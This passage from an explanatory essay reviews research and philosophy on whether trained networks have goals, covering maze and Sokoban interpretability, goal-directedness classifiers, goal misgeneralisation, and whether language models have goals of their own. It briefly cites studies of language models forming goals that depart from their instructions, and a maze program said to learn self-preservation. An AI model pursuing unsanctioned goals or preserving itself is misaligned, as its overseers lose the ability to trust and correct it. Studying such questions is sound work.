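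Mini and colleagues say they found representations of the network's goal, but their edits seem closer to giving it a false belief about where the cheese is. After an edit, the network went roughly where it would have gone if the cheese had been at the edited location. Changing the goal would make the network pursue something else in the same maze, such as the square furthest from the cheese. Still, the edits are good evidence that the network uses information about the cheese to navigate, rather than reaching it by chance.

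### Plans for pushing boxes

Neither of these experiments shows that a network searches through plans, as Hubinger and colleagues' definition requires. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) mentions a reason to doubt that networks would learn to search this way. Earlier research found that one common type of deep network works much like a collection of short, fairly independent paths, which would limit how long a chain of reasoning it could carry out.

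*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) offers evidence that some networks learn to plan without being given a planning procedure or a model of their environment. The paper studies an agent trained on 250 million steps of Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in an 8-by-8 grid. A careless push can make the puzzle impossible to solve. The agent's network does three rounds of internal calculation before each move.

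Bush and colleagues looked for plans using *linear probes*, simple classifiers that make predictions from a weighted sum of a network's internal activity. For each square, one probe predicted whether the agent would later push a box off it, and in which direction. Another predicted whether the agent would step onto the square, and from where. The simplest probes had only 160 adjustable numbers, so they could hardly have computed the solution to a puzzle themselves. They did far better than similar probes that were given only the board, which suggests that the network had already computed the moves they predicted.

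When Bush and colleagues drew the predictions as arrows on the board, the arrows usually formed routes from boxes to targets. Over successive rounds of calculation, these routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. In one example, the network began with a short route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. By altering the internal activity that stood for the arrows, Bush and colleagues could get the agent to form and carry out a different plan. The plans emerged during training at the same time as the agent began to play better when given extra time to calculate.

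This is good evidence of internal search, at least in one small game. It is weaker evidence of an explicitly represented objective, because the probes recover where the boxes will go, not a rule the network uses to score its plans. The routes grow backward from the targets, which suggests that the plans are for getting boxes onto them. But a network could have learned to build routes this way without storing a separate representation of the goal "boxes on targets" that an engineer could replace with another goal.

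### Teaching a classifier what a goal looks like

Bush and colleagues chose in advance what to look for in one game, whereas Xu and Rivera wanted a test that could measure how goal-directed any system is. They consider a policy goal-directed if optimising a randomly chosen reward function is much more likely to produce it than choosing actions at random. They give extra credit for *sparse* rewards, which depend on only a few states or actions, over *dense* rewards, which depend on most or all of them. Sparse rewards are simpler to state and should require an agent to look further ahead. They train a classifier on examples of each kind and use it to rate new policies.

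The first test used 10,000 tiny artificial worlds, each with ten states and four actions. In half of them, the researchers computed the best policy for some reward function, and in the other half they chose the policy at random. The most useful clue for telling optimal policies from random ones was whether a policy stayed in the same state forever, which optimal policies did less often. The classifiers weren't good enough to tell policies for sparse rewards from policies for dense ones.

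In a simulated taxi game, the classifiers learned to separate 50 policies trained on sparse rewards from 50 trained on dense ones. The results for new policies were inconclusive. For example, the classifiers grouped policies trained on the game's own reward with those trained on dense rewards, although the game's reward is fairly sparse.

In their last experiment, Xu and Rivera further trained copies of Llama 2, a *language model* (a network trained to predict text), on maths problems. Some copies learned from their errors on every *token* (a word or piece of a word), while others learned from only one randomly chosen token in each text. Xu and Rivera trained a classifier to tell these two groups apart by their internal activity, then used it to rate copies trained on a different set of maths problems. They report an accuracy above 70% for the copies that had learned from every token. The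 classifier rated copies that had learned from ten tokens between the other two groups.

Xu and Rivera draw an analogy between sparse rewards and training a model with feedback on only one token in each text, but the connection to goals is unclear. Such a model is learning the same task as one that gets feedback on every token, just with less feedback. Their classifier may only be detecting how much feedback a model received.

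Rajcic and Søgaard make a more general objection to this approach. Researchers train such a classifier on common examples of goal-directed systems and hope it will recognise others. Its criteria for goal-directedness therefore come from whoever chose and labelled the examples. If researchers label the sparsely trained copies "goal-directed", a high score shows that sparse training leaves traces in a network, but not that those traces have anything to do with goals.

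They also argue that the same goal can take very different forms in different systems, and even within one, so there may be no common sign for a classifier to detect. As an illustration, they trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and used other classifiers to try to identify which task each network had learned from its raw connection strengths. The classifiers did no better than chance. But the connection strengths completely determine how a network sorts things, so unless the two tasks happened to have the same solution, the classifiers failed to extract information that was there. Anyone could have found out which task a network had learned by running it on examples of both.

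### From correlation to control

Interventions partly answer Rajcic and Søgaard. A probe can pick up something that accompanies a network's decisions without influencing them, as a heart's thump accompanies its pumping. But if a researcher changes that part of the network and the network's behavior changes as she predicted, that part must influence the decisions. The maze network's eleven channels passed this test, though not perfectly, and so did the arrows in Sokoban.

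A researcher who can steer an agent by editing its network still has to decide what the edited parts represent. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine a mouse that learns to look for cheese but is aware only of looking for something yellow. Langosco and colleagues found something similar in an actual network. They trained an agent to go to a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red diagonal line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. If a researcher had found the channels that tracked the yellow line before the gem was introduced, and had steered the agent by editing them, she would have been wrong to say that they represented lines, even though her edits worked.

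Identifying the mouse's goal requires both editing the network, which can show that part of it guides the mouse's movements, and introducing new objects, which can show what that part responds to. Rajcic and Søgaard would still deny that this evidence settles what the goal is. They think the goal is cheese, even though nothing in the mouse represents more than yellow. In their view, an agent's surroundings partly define its goal, so examining its insides could never be enough.

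They combine this with an interpretationist view close to Dennett's, on which several descriptions of an agent's goals can be equally valid if each predicts well in its own context. The maze network fits this view fairly well. "It goes for the cheese when the cheese is near, and otherwise tends toward the corner" predicts more than either goal alone, and there seems little point in asking which one the network really has. But knowing the network's internals can also improve predictions. Mini and colleagues could tell where the network would probably go after an edit to its internals that no maze would have produced, which they couldn't have learned from watching it solve mazes. An interpretationist can accept this as further evidence about which description fits best, but the choice between descriptions then depends largely on facts about the network.

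### Where a machine's desires could come from

Some philosophers start from how a system got its goals. Patrick Butlin's *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (2022) applies Dretske's account to systems trained by reinforcement learning. That account requires a process that recruits inner states to cause movements. Reinforcement seems to do this, since it strengthens whatever led to reward.

Dretske's account leaves the CoinRun agent's goal ambiguous. Some inner state made the agent run right, and training strengthened that state's influence because running right led to the coin. In the training levels, the state could have indicated either that the coin lay ahead or that the level continued to the right, because both were always true together. Dretske had the same difficulty with bacteria that follow magnetic fields away from oxygen. His account may explain how a trained network can have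 goals at all, but determining which goals it has would require more varied training.

*Artificial superintelligence and its limits* argues that a new desire must come from an existing one or from an outside influence, such as a programmer or natural selection. A machine therefore can't acquire a fundamentally new desire on its own. Looking out of the window can correct someone's belief that it is raining, but it can't make them want rain unless they already want something that rain would bring.

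The paper calls a desire *productive* to the extent that it can guide behaviour in many different situations. A rabbit's hunger is productive because it gives rise to a desire to eat salad when the rabbit sees some, and to other desires in other situations. AlphaZero, a program that plays chess better than any human, has a much less productive desire, which is to get the pieces on a digital board into a winning position. It doesn't want to win chess matches. If it did, and knew enough about the world, it would try to persuade people to play. Since unproductive desires can't produce more productive ones, AlphaZero could improve at chess indefinitely without wanting anything beyond the board.

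One objection is that evolution turned very specialised organisms into animals with general desires. The paper replies that natural selection was an outside influence. Training is also an outside influence, so the argument allows a network to acquire new desires during training. But an outside influence can produce a desire without determining what the desire is for. Training gave the CoinRun agent its tendency to run right, though its trainers rewarded it only for getting coins.

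The argument is also hard to reconcile with the paper's view of desires. *Artificial superintelligence and its limits* follows Dennett in attributing beliefs and desires to a system when doing so helps predict its behavior. On that view, a system has a new desire as soon as attributing one gives better predictions, however the change came about. The claim that desires can come only from other desires or from outside requires desires to be inner states that produce one another, and successful prediction alone can't show that they are.

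The physicist Max Tegmark describes a program that controls a character in a maze, where it scores points by saving sheep and can be killed by a wolf. He says the program learns to preserve itself. The paper replies that it learns only which sequence of moves earns the most points, and that it wouldn't avoid a different predator. A better way to settle such questions may be to put a different predator in the maze and see what the program does, much as Langosco and colleagues moved the coin.

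### Whose goals a language model has

Heylighen argues that language models have no goals except those that people give them. He calls them *allotelic*, from the Greek for "other" and "goal". A model can form subgoals, but only to carry out a task that a user has set. It also acquires preferences from human writing and from people's ratings of its answers, but he doesn't count these as "inherent values", because the model doesn't have to do anything to stay in existence. If the electricity failed, the model would stop, and the data centre's staff would have to restore it. He says technologies survive by being useful to people, so nothing in a model's history would have given it a drive of its own.

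Much of this follows from the view that goals depend on self-maintenance, and anyone who rejects that view can reject the conclusion. The claim that a model's goals all come from its users is easier to test, and it seems too strong. Rajcic and Søgaard cite two studies, from 2024 and 2025, in which language models' written reasoning showed them forming goals that departed from their explicit instructions, but they warn that interpreting such records involves a lot of subjective judgment. The objection doesn't depend on these studies, because Heylighen himself says that developers must train models to refuse some requests, such as one for bomb-making instructions, and a model that refuses isn't pursuing the user's goal.

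He could reply that the refusal serves its developers' goals, which are still other people's. But a model's preferences come from many people who want different things, including those who wrote its training texts, those who rated its answers and whoever is using it now. The model partly determines whose wishes prevail in a given conversation. Training can also produce a tendency that nobody wanted, such as the CoinRun agent's tendency to run through a wall.

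Heylighen's own comparison with animals makes it harder to distinguish between goals fixed from within and goals fixed by the process that selected the agent. He describes a language model's choice of its next word as a form of vicarious selection, since the model rejects continuations that people would find wrong or useless. An animal's sense of taste selects food in a similar way, and would continue to do so if natural selection stopped. Engineers typically freeze a model's connections after training, and the model continues to reject the same continuations without their involvement.

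Heylighen stresses that a poisonous berry can kill an animal, whereas no prompt can threaten a model in that way. This may well be a reason to think that nothing matters *to* the model, which is his main concern when he discusses whether such systems can suffer. It is less clearly a reason to deny that the model pursues anything, because an agent can have goals other than its own survival, as a bird does when she dies attacking a snake to save her eggs.

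He also observes that if a model seems upset in one conversation, its answers to anyone else don't change, and that deleting the conversation removes every trace of it. A goal that exists only in a conversation would disappear in the same way, but one that training had built into the connections would reappear in every new conversation, whatever the user asked for. An experimenter could look for such a goal by giving the same model many unrelated tasks and checking whether it kept steering toward an outcome that none of them called for.
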